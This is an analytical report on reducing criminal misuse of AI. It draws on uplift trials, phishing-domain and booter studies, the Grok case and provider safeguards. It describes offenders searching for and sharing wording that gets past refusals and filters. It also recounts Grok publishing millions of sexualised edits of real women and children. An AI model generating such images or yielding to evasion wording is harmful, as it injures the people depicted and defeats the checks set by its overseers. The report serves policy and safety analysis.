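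Practitioners disagree about what the trials are for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes the way people work. Such descriptions help find bottlenecks, but estimating risk also requires knowing the size of the gain. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about such problems. They report that one emerging solution is a shared library of standard tasks, which would at least make results easier to compare.

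### The harmful capability uplift ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure called harmful capability uplift:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a value of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. The people without AI should still have search engines and other ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues also want every study to test the AI alone, to find out whether the human adds anything. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some novices could have improved their results by copying the model's answer.

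Applied to the two biology trials, the ratio gives very different results.

| Trial and task | Without AI | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture only | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all computer tasks | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.5 |

The ratio is easy to understand, and it includes a comparison with ordinary tools, which many safety tests leave out. But Vaccaro and colleagues also claim that it allows meaningful comparisons between studies with different measures, which is doubtful. Suppose AI raises the average plan score from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, so that U is 2. If the researchers had numbered the same scale from 0 to 5, the scores would be 1 and 3, and U would be 3. Ratios of success rates don't have this problem.

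The ratio can also vary a lot between similar trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list two Anthropic trials in which people drafted plans to acquire biological weapons. For the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, U was 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in the other.

When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial it could easily happen by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, nobody in a group of ten will succeed about 60% of the time.

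A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in harm. Suppose a crime has six steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The novice's chance of completing all six is 1.6%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing all six rises to 11.8%, so U, the ratio of the two, is 7.5. An expert who has a 90% chance at each step completes the crime 53% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 95%, the expert succeeds 74% of the time, and U is 1.4. The expert has gained about 20 percentage points and the novice about 10, even though the novice's U is much higher. Because the ratio tends to be larger for offenders who start with almost no chance, researchers should also report the success rates with and without AI.

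### What the trials leave out

Trials measure what people can do once they have agreed to try, not whether an offender would keep trying. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, and the participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Many would-be offenders would give up much sooner, while others would carry on for years, far beyond the roughly 150 hours that the trial allowed. AI could also make beginners more persistent by getting them past the first frustrating steps, or less persistent by wasting weeks of their time on bad advice. A trial that pays people to attend will mostly fail to detect these effects.

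The participants also had to work alone. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post in them. Offenders often learn from one another, and a novice who can ask an experienced friend has less need of a chatbot. A trial that rules out this help compares the chatbot with a weaker alternative than offenders may have, so it may overstate uplift. It could also understate uplift, because offenders in a group can share the prompts that work.

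Participants in a trial don't risk prison, but a real offender does, and might avoid a hosted chatbot for fear that the company keeps records, or prefer it to an accomplice who could inform on them. Fear of arrest also changes which steps are difficult. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an offender would have to get without attracting attention. The plans in Gupta and colleagues' study had to cover acquiring materials and avoiding the authorities, but nobody carried out the plans, so the graders could only estimate whether those parts would work.

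The trial's largest omission is the choice to offend at all. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a character with a life story and a motive, and set the target, weapon and budget. This is a sensible way to study planning, but it takes the choice to offend for granted, and situational crime prevention tries to influence that choice. If a crime becomes easier, some people who would never have considered it may try, and others will still have no interest. Researchers can't estimate the size of either group from a trial in which volunteers are told what to attempt.

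## Which kinds of friction have reduced other crimes

If making a crime easier tempts some people to try it, small obstacles should put some of them off. An offender can still choose to get past this kind of friction, whereas a true barrier stops everyone who meets it. The same measure can be a barrier to one person and friction to another. An identity check stops a teenager who has only his own passport, but a gang that buys stolen passports in bulk can pass it for a few dollars each time.

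Punishment also discourages crime, but it comes long after the offence and reaches few offenders. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) points out that offenders drop out of the justice system at every stage from report to arrest, charge and prison. Friction applies to each attempt as it happens. The two overlap when a measure makes people expect to be caught, as when police show a warning to someone about to order an illegal service.

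### When small costs matter

Friction should work best on crimes with thin profit margins. Suppose a fake bank website brings in $12 on average and costs $10 to run, including $1 for the web address. If the address rises to $4, each site loses $1, and a criminal who wants to make money would stop making them. The extra $3 wouldn't deter a gang that expects $500,000 from holding a hospital's files to ransom.

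It also matters how often the offender has to pay:

added cost per offence = F ÷ n + c

Here F is a one-time cost, n is the number of offences that share it, and c is a cost that recurs with every offence. If a gang spends $5,000 on finding a way round a security check and then opens 10,000 accounts, the check adds 50 cents to the cost of each account. A $5 fee per account would add $50,000 in total, and the cost per account would stay at $5 however many the gang opened. One-time costs add the most per offence for beginners, who commit few offences, until someone sells them the method cheaply.

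Delay matters most when the urge to offend is brief. In Germany, fines for riding without a helmet deterred people who stole motorcycles on impulse. Similarly, someone who wants to knock an opponent out of an online game tonight may lose interest by tomorrow. A week's delay won't stop a spy who has planned an intrusion for months.

### The price of a web address

Phishing sites need web addresses, and for years the cheapest source was Freenom, a Dutch company that ran the national domains of Mali (.ml), Gabon (.ga) and three other places. It gave addresses away and earned money from advertising on the expired ones. *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023), an annual count by the consultancy Interisle, found that Freenom provided 14% of phishing domains worldwide in 2022. Freenom stopped offering addresses in January 2023, after a Dutch court appointed a supervisory director to its board and Meta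 sued it. By April, phishers had almost stopped using its domains.

Total recorded phishing also fell.

| Period | Phishing attacks | Domains reported for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2022 | 404,914 | 248,414 |
| August–October 2022 | 568,856 | 296,540 |
| November 2022–January 2023 | 564,592 | 426,364 |
| February–April 2023 | 382,422 | 208,031 |

Attacks fell by 32% and domains by 51% between the last two periods, but both counts were unusually high in the earlier one. Compared with May–July 2022, attacks were down only 6% and domains 16%. Freenom's closure can't alone explain the halving of domains if its share was still about 14%. Either its share had grown by late 2022 or other phishing declined at the same time. Interisle attributes only part of the fall to Freenom.

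Interisle correctly predicted that phishers would replace the lost addresses. Its *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) again counted just over 1.1 million phishing domains in a year. Phishers had moved to cheap new domains and to services, often free, that let customers put a site under an address the provider already owns.

The closure may still have slowed the growth of phishing. Yearly attacks had risen by 65% to 1.85 million in the year to April 2023. The 2024 report's figures imply about 1.9 million in the following year, and Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports nearly two million for the year after that. There would have been far more attacks if they had kept growing by 60% a year, but there is no comparison group to show whether that growth would have continued, and a change in reporting could produce the same flattening.

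#### The INFERMAL study

The Freenom case covers the disappearance of one supplier of free addresses. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined which terms of sale are associated with phishing across the rest of the market. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, funded the study.

The researchers collected web addresses from three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked sites with innocent owners, they kept only domains that were less than 90 days old when blocklisted and that a registrar (a company that sells domains) or a registry (the operator of an ending such as .com) soon disabled. They had data on prices and services for 14,474 of these domains, sold by 31 registrars. Nearly half of these 14,474 domains had been offered for $2 or less.

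Their first model predicts the number of phishing domains for each combination of registrar and ending:

ln(expected number of phishing domains) = constant + sum of (coefficient × feature)

The second model compares the phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones to estimate the odds that a domain is malicious. The two models give very different impressions.

| Feature | Number of phishing domains | Odds that a domain is malicious |
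|---|---|---|
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% higher | 1.3% higher |
| Price lower by $1 | About 7% higher | No significant difference |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% lower | 19% lower |
| Registrar accepts cryptocurrency | 30% higher | No significant difference |

The first model also links automatic registration through software to a 401% increase in phishing domains, and checks on email addresses or phone numbers to a 70% decrease. But the model does not account for a registrar's size, and a popular registrar will sell more domains to phishers because it sells more domains to everyone. Taken literally, the model also implies that a $10 discount multiplies phishing domains by more than 50, whereas in the second model the odds increase by about 14%. The first model also associates free security certificates with 81% fewer phishing domains, though it is hard to see why a free certificate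 would deter phishers.

The second model better shows whether a measure affects phishers more than other customers, and it suggests that discounts and restrictions have a modest effect. But it can't show whether a phisher who avoids one registrar gives up or goes to another. ICANN says in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) that the results are correlations and do not show that any single feature causes abuse. It adds that phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and legitimate ones $8.62.

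Price matters less to criminals who pay with stolen credit cards. Nosyk and colleagues found phishing domains priced as high as $69 and suggest that stolen cards could explain such purchases. Identity checks may deter these buyers better than fees, but their effect depends on how well the registry carries them out. Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings. When the Chinese registry first demanded documents and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, spammers moved to other endings. The later abuse suggests that phishers have found ways around the checks or that the registry now applies them less strictly.

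Takedown speed had almost no relationship with the number of phishing domains. On average, sites stayed up for about an hour after being added to a blocklist, which may be long enough to collect some passwords. But nearly all registrars acted within hours, so the study can't show how phishers would respond to a registrar that took weeks.

### Cutting off payments

Many online crimes rely on others to process payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled the money for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replicas and software they studied. Replacing a bank is harder than replacing a web address, which made payments a promising place to intervene. But the finding doesn't show how much spam would stop if the banks dropped the sellers.

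Research on booters provides some evidence that friction reduces crime. Booters are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes two studies of what happened when PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Operators began accepting Bitcoin, but their revenue still fell. At one large booter, vDOS, only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

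That is a large loss of customers for a fairly small inconvenience, and it fits the idea that friction stops casual offenders. But the studies measured revenue and customers, not attacks. Some of the missing 89% may have gone to a competitor that still had a working PayPal account. vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

### Taking down attack-for-hire services

Researchers know more about police action against booters because they can record attacks directly. They run decoy servers of the kind that booters misuse to amplify traffic, and log each attempt to use one. Collier and colleagues fitted a model of trend and seasonal variation to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks dropped well below it. They found five, each close in time to a known event. The last two rows of the table come from *Assessing the Aftermath*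 (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which studied later takedowns.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Further sentence for one author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
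| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

The first five rows probably overstate how reliably these events reduce attacks. Collier and colleagues searched for drops in attacks and then matched them to events, with many to choose from. Several other arrests and sentencings in the same period had no visible effect. The variation between countries is better evidence of a causal link. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led the takedown.

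Christmas could also explain the fall in attacks after the December takedowns. Vu and colleagues found a significant fall after the 2022 seizures in all four of their datasets, although where the data separated attack types, only the type most associated with booters fell significantly. Two of the datasets also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, so the researchers treat the 2022 fall as an upper limit on what the police achieved. Their model's coefficients imply falls of 13% to 43%, depending on the dataset.

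The seizures damaged individual booters. Of the 48 seized in December 2022, 23 never came back. The others returned in a median of 19 hours, but their new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The number of attacks still recovered, and the two largest booters, which together reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary of the research, attributes the recovery to a scattering of smaller services.

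In the second round of seizures, booter operators set up replacement sites faster but took longer to return. They took a median of eight hours to get a newly registered domain working in the first round, while the nine booters that police seized in both rounds took one hour the second time. All 11 booters seized in the second round came back, but the median time from seizure to return rose from 19 hours to 42. Some operators have a new domain ready in advance. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter seized in December 2018 that was popular again within three days, on a domain registered the previous June, and customers could still log in with their old passwords.

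### Warning people before they offend

Police have also tried to reach customers before they buy. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts, shown only to British users, that told people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, scaled to start from the same level. Before the campaign, the trend had a slope of 3.2 for British targets and 5.3 for American ones. During the campaign, the British slope fell to −0.1 while the American slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on British targets stayed flat until August and then began to grow again.

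This result may be too impressive to credit to a campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. The adverts received only 517 clicks in their first month, although people may have read the warning without clicking. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*) point out that British police were also visiting potential offenders at home during this period. The visits, alone or combined with the adverts, could have caused the change.

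Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries, using data from the same network of decoy servers. They compared each country before and during its campaign with similar countries that ran no adverts. Five of the seven had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the two Dutch campaigns.

These results cast doubt on the British finding, but they don't show that adverts are useless. The adverts reached people searching in a country, while the data counted attacks on targets in that country, wherever the attackers were. In leaked data from one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that stopped 30% of domestic attackers would reduce the recorded total by only about 14%. Most of the seven comparisons were too imprecise to detect a change of that size.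 The third round of campaigns also covered hacking in general, so its message was less specific than the British one.

Warnings can come even later, when the person is already trying to get in. Moneva and Leukfeldt review several experiments of this kind. A warning banner on decoy computers set up to attract hackers did not reduce the number of intrusions or repeat visits, but it shortened intrusions in two studies. Critics object that these experiments couldn't distinguish people from automated programs, which would ignore a warning.

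Warnings worked better on people seeking pornography. In an experiment by Prichard and colleagues, some warning banners halved visits to a site that advertised "barely legal" material. Researchers can't offer illegal images, so they have to use a legal substitute. People who seek illegal material may be more determined, or more afraid of a warning because they have more to lose. Someone who turns back from one site can also open another, which a count of visits to the first would miss.

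### Shared suppliers, repeated costs and early warnings

The measures act on different steps of the crime, and only some of the studies followed offenders long enough to show whether the effect lasted.

| Measure | Family of technique | Step affected | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing Freenom | Raise the effort | Getting a web address | Lasting at Freenom; phishers replaced the domains within about a year |
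| Registration prices and checks | Raise the effort and risk | Getting a web address | Unknown |
| Closing PayPal accounts | Cut the rewards | Collecting payment | Unknown |
| Closing the HackForums market | Raise the effort | Finding customers | 13 weeks |
| Seizing booters | Raise the effort and risk | Running the service | Up to 10 weeks |
| British search adverts | Raise the risk, remove excuses | Looking for a service | About 8 months, if the adverts caused it |
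| Warning banners | Raise the risk, remove excuses | Entering a site or computer | Unknown |

Measures against something that many offenders share seem to reduce crime more than measures against one offender at a time. The closure of HackForums' market affected every booter that advertised there and had the longest effect of the five events before 2020, while the effect of taking down Webstresser alone lasted three weeks. But the effect of the December 2018 seizures lasted almost as long as that of the HackForums closure, and the much larger operation in 2022 had a shorter effect. A shared supplier is a good target only while it is hard to replace. Phishers could replace Freenom with other cheap suppliers. Booter operators found HackForums harder to replace, since a successor forum attracted only about 800 members before it closed.

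The case against one-time obstacles is stronger than the case for recurring ones. Every booter that police seized in May 2023 came back, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Recurring obstacles such as fees ought to remain effective for longer, because practice doesn't make a fee smaller. The INFERMAL results are consistent with this, but they cover only six months, and the experience of .cn suggests that even a recurring check can lose its effect.

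Early warnings are cheap enough to be worth trying even though the evidence for them is weak, especially for young or casual offenders who may not know they are breaking the law. It is uncertain whether they prevent much crime, because the most favourable result comes from one country and later campaigns did not reproduce it.

A registrar could test directly whether repeated friction reduces phishing. It could charge randomly chosen new customers slightly more, or check their phone numbers, and then compare how many of their domains and other new customers' domains end up on a blocklist. To find out whether phishers had gone elsewhere, it would need data from other registrars.

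## Barriers that AI providers can raise

An AI provider that runs a model on its own computers is better placed to make misuse harder than a domain registrar is, because the provider must process every request an offender sends to the model. The table sorts the main measures into the five families of situational prevention.

| Measure | Family | Whom it burdens most | Does the cost recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
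| Refusals | Raise the effort | Casual users | Until the user finds wording that works |
| Filters | Raise the effort | Casual and moderately skilled users | Yes, if the provider keeps updating them |
| Removing training data | Raise the effort | People who can't retrain a model | No |
| Identity checks | Raise the effort and risk | People who would have to use their own name | Once per account |
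| Tiered access | Raise the effort and risk | People without a credible employer | Mostly once |
| Usage limits | Raise the effort, cut the rewards | High-volume offenders | Yes |
| Price | Raise the effort | The curious, and crimes with thin margins | Yes |
| Monitoring | Raise the risk | Repeat offenders | Yes |
| Bans | Raise the effort, cut the rewards | People who can't easily replace an account | Once per ban |
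| Reports to police | Raise the risk | Identifiable people within reach of the police | Yes |
| Warnings | Remove excuses, raise the risk | People unsure of the law | Yes, but users may stop reading them |
| Default settings | Raise the effort, reduce provocations | Casual users | Once, if users can change them |

Most tests of these measures count how many harmful prompts a model refuses. Evidence that a measure reduces misuse must come from actual use, ideally from a comparison with a similar service that made no changes. Such evidence is scarce, and the best of it concerns sexualised images.

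### Refusals and filters

Providers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it when it does so. They can also add a filter, a separate program that checks the request or the answer and can block the exchange or pass it to a less capable model. Providers can update a filter without retraining the model.

Both measures stop people who give up after one refusal. A more persistent offender will look for wording that gets through, and once he finds it he can reuse it or share it. A provider that keeps blocking such wording can force him to search repeatedly. Suppose an offender spends two hours finding wording that works and then makes 50 requests a day. If the wording lasts 100 days, the search adds an average of about 1.4 seconds to each request. If the provider blocks it after two days, the search adds 72 seconds. Forum members have complained that such prompts soon stopped working,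 which suggests that some providers do force offenders to keep searching.

Amazon's trial of attack planning also gives some evidence that safeguards can reduce the help people get, since the material uplift for radiological plans disappeared after the company added safeguards. This result is more informative than a refusal rate because participants were trying to use the answers, though none of the participants were real offenders.

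### The Grok case

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok would publish the result. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) describes the feature as initially free, with daily limits. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in the photographs or put them in bikinis.

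*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from that date. These totals come from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and include harmless images.

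Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and classified 12,995 as sexualised. It extrapolated from this sample to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's output, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

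The non-profit AI Forensics measured a share before and after X restricted the feature. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports the earlier figure, and *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports the later one.

| Measured by | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised men, women and children | 65%, or about 3 million |
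| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed people | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% of images |

The newspaper's figure works out to about 8,300 images an hour and the campaign group's to about 11,400. The three estimates agree fairly well, given that the group used the broadest definition, which covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging age would widen it.

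#### Before and after the restrictions

X first relied on the threat of punishment. Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X publicly promised action on 4 January. Oh's count of 6,700 images an hour covered the next two days. Meanwhile, X's moderators told at least one victim that they had found no violation in a post she reported, which must have made the threat less convincing.

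On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing and introduce some location-based blocks (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

The share of images showing minimal attire fell from about half to below 10%, and the total number of images fell too. As a hypothetical example, if the total halved while the sexualised share fell from 50% to 10%, the number of sexualised images would fall by 90%. X announced the second restriction only on 14 January, so much of the fall probably came from the payment requirement or from unannounced filters. The data can't separate these two causes. Public interest may also have been fading, but a drop this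 large within a week of a new restriction is unlikely to be a coincidence.

These figures cover only what Grok posted on X. The restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit images. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on 19 January the organisation examined 2,000 user conversations, the overwhelming majority of which depicted nudity or sexual activity. That finding doesn't show how many of the images depicted real people without their consent, since Grok also openly offered adult content.

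Social Media Today reports that the paywall reduced the number of sexualised images on X, but that Wired journalists found dozens of links to such images on Grok's site months later. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported findings that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented. By then Ofcom, the British regulator, was deciding whether X had broken the law.

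A European Union ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The Grok case gives some support to the view that better enforcement was needed, since X made its largest changes within days of a public outcry and needed no new technology to make them.

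#### Did ease of use matter?

Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but Oh's data make it very hard to believe that everyone who wanted such images could already get them and that Grok changed only where people made them, not how many they made. On the day Grok produced 6,700 new images an hour, the other top five websites averaged 79. Even if each of the five produced 79, together they made about 395 an hour, or 6% of Grok's output, so Grok's users can't mostly have been former customers of those sites.

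The older ways of getting these images also took more effort. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found 16,876 requests over 41 days on a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make them. Only 22.6% received a matching response, or about 93 a day. At Oh's rate, Grok produced more than that every minute. Three-quarters of the requests were for images of people who were not celebrities, so people already wanted such images before Grok made them easy to get.

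The comparison still exaggerates the effect of ease. Oh counted only what websites published, and private apps may have produced far more. Many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis, whereas specialist tools typically produce nudes, so some Grok users may never have wanted what those tools offered. Publicity also mattered, since Grok could already edit photographs before Musk's post and the 14-fold increase came after millions of people had heard about it.

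Grok's default of replying in public probably contributed too. Each image humiliated its subject in front of other users, which some requesters may have wanted, and showed those users what to ask for. Cornish and Clarke's techniques for reducing provocations include discouraging imitation. Keeping results private by default would have discouraged some imitation, but it would also have made the abuse harder for outsiders to count.

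*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), found that more than half of 1,625 abusive requests in a one-hour sample from 7 January used similar or repeated language. Filters could have caught many of these with little effect on other users. CIR also argues that basic safeguards work, citing the far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana. This evidence is weaker because those products don't normally post their results under the victim's photograph.

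The Grok case is strong evidence that ease affects how much abuse casual users commit, but much weaker evidence about determined users. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that requests on a 4chan board rose after the United States passed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against non-consensual intimate images. The board averaged about 3,300 more posts than a statistical comparison built from other forums. The increase is uncertain because the p-value was 0.10, the lowest possible in a test that ranks ten forums, but there was no sign of a decrease.

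### Price and usage limits

X's payment requirement charged people for something they had been getting for free and linked their requests to a billing record. CIR points out that paying users are easier to identify and find it harder to return after a ban, although X also accepts cryptocurrency. Critics said that X was simply selling the ability to abuse people. CIR and the critics can both be right, because a paywall with no other safeguards still lets anyone who pays continue the abuse.

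Price alone is unlikely to deter a scammer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text. At that rate, writing 1,000 messages of 200 tokens each costs $8, not counting the charge for reading the prompts. A scammer could also use a cheaper model, and providers tend to lower their prices. Charging for access instead of offering it free has the most effect on people acting on a whim.

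Usage limits mainly hinder misuse that requires many messages. A cap of 50 messages a day barely affects someone harassing one person, but a scammer who depends on thousands of conversations would need many accounts. The cap therefore works only as well as the checks on opening new accounts.

### Identity checks and tiered access

Offenders and professionals make some of the same requests. For example, a thief and a security engineer may both ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of software, and no filter can reliably tell them apart by the wording. With tiered access, providers try to solve this problem by checking the user as well as the request.

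Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. OpenAI also offers verified access for security work. Restricting access matters because attackers with such a model could exploit a known flaw before many organisations had installed the fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that an earlier Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

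Verification mainly burdens people who can't show a legitimate reason for access. A novice would have to invent an employer and attach a name to their requests, which raises both the effort and the risk. Organised groups could bribe an employee of an approved organisation or steal an account, and spread the effort and expense over everything they then do with the model. Providers therefore need to keep monitoring users after they pass verification.

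Neither company has yet provided evidence that its arrangement reduces the number of attacks. The logic behind these arrangements is sound, because they can let a provider set stricter filters for the public without depriving defenders of the model. But the benefit could be small for any crime where a weaker model is good enough for offenders.

### Removing dangerous training data

A provider can remove dangerous material from the data before training, so that the model contains less dangerous knowledge. Refusals, filters and account checks leave that knowledge in place. Removing the material is particularly attractive for open-weight models, which the provider's filters and bans can't protect. However, a model trained without material on cyberattacks may still be able to help with many of them, because much of hacking requires only ordinary programming and an understanding of how computers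 work.

The effect of removing the material also depends on how easily an attacker can try again. Suppose an attack has five steps and removing the material lowers the model's chance of completing each one from 90% to 80%. The chance of completing all five falls from 59% to 33%. If the attacker gets two independent tries at each step, it falls only from 95% to 82%. Real steps vary in difficulty and failures aren't independent, but removal hinders an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed much less than one who gets a single chance.

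A skilled user could also teach the missing material back to the model and publish the result, so nobody else would have to repeat the work. The test score after removal is therefore only a temporary guide to what offenders can do. The AI Security Institute warns that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Removing data may delay and reduce that risk, but a lower test score would not by itself show that attackers do less damage.

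### Monitoring, bans and warnings

A provider that monitors accounts can spot patterns that no single request reveals, such as hundreds of romantic conversations under different names. It can then ban the account or report its owner to the police. The ban counts that Anthropic and OpenAI publish show that they detect some misuse. To find out how much misuse a ban prevents, a provider would have to estimate how many banned users return, how soon they return and how much misuse they commit afterwards.

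Evidence from booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, suggests that banning accounts may not achieve much on its own. Many seized booters returned within a day or two, but they lost most of their visitors. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scams has no visitors to lose, so a new account may be almost as good as the old one. A ban is harder to get around if opening an account requires payment or proof of identity.

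Only six of the twenty most prolific abusers of Grok had joined X in 2025, although CIR had expected them to be using new, disposable accounts. Most had older accounts that they might not have wanted to lose. This suggests that the threat of a ban could have deterred some of them, but one hour of data can't show whether the pattern is typical.

Police have a harder time acting on reports when offenders are scattered across the world. CIR recommended flagging users in places with laws against these images, such as Britain and the European Union. It located 16 of the top 20 accounts, and only two of those, one in Britain and one in Spain, were in the places it named. Police can still pursue serious cases, but reports will mostly deter people who live where the police are likely to follow up.

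Warnings are the least tested of these measures for AI. In one experiment, warning banners halved visits to a pornography site. A chatbot could similarly tell a user that making a sexual image of a classmate is a crime, which might deter a teenager who thinks of it as a joke. A professional fraudster already knows that fraud is illegal, so a warning would deter him only if it convinced him that someone was watching.

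### The cost to legitimate users

In *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) use the term Misuse–Use Tradeoff for the balance between harmful use prevented and beneficial use lost. They argue that restricting a capability can be warranted when other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted intervention is available. The trade-off is unfavourable if a restriction reduces beneficial use more than misuse.

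A simple version of the calculation, which ignores offenders who go elsewhere, is:

net benefit = (misuse blocked × harm per misuse) − (legitimate use blocked × loss per use)

Suppose a model receives a million security questions a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter stops 90% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It prevents 900 harmful answers and blocks 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 for each harmful answer prevented. If each blocked professional loses $5 worth of time, the filter is worth having only if a harmful answer does more than about $55 of damage on average. The average would easily exceed $55 if the answers help people break into hospitals, but it might not if most of them end up in failed experiments.

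The balance between preventing misuse and hindering legitimate users differs between crimes. Hardly anyone has a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, so a filter against it hinders few legitimate users. A tailored phishing email looks much like a tailored sales email, so a filter strict enough to stop the phishing would also block many sales emails. Few people need detailed help with toxins, and most of those who do work for organisations that can prove the need, so tiered access suits this case better than a filter.

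Providers can improve the trade-off by making their filters more accurate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards also diverted some benign requests, and Axios reports that the company expected this to happen less often as testing continued. But error rates don't measure all the harm to legitimate users. An independent security researcher or a student may never apply for verified access, and a user who has learned to expect refusals may stop asking.

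Blocking defenders can also lead to more crime. If a hospital's only security engineer can't get help finding a flaw, the flaw stays open to attackers who have other tools. In cybersecurity in particular, some of the legitimate use that a barrier blocks would have prevented crime, so that use should count both as a drawback of the barrier and as a reduction in the crime it prevents.

### Defences further along the chain

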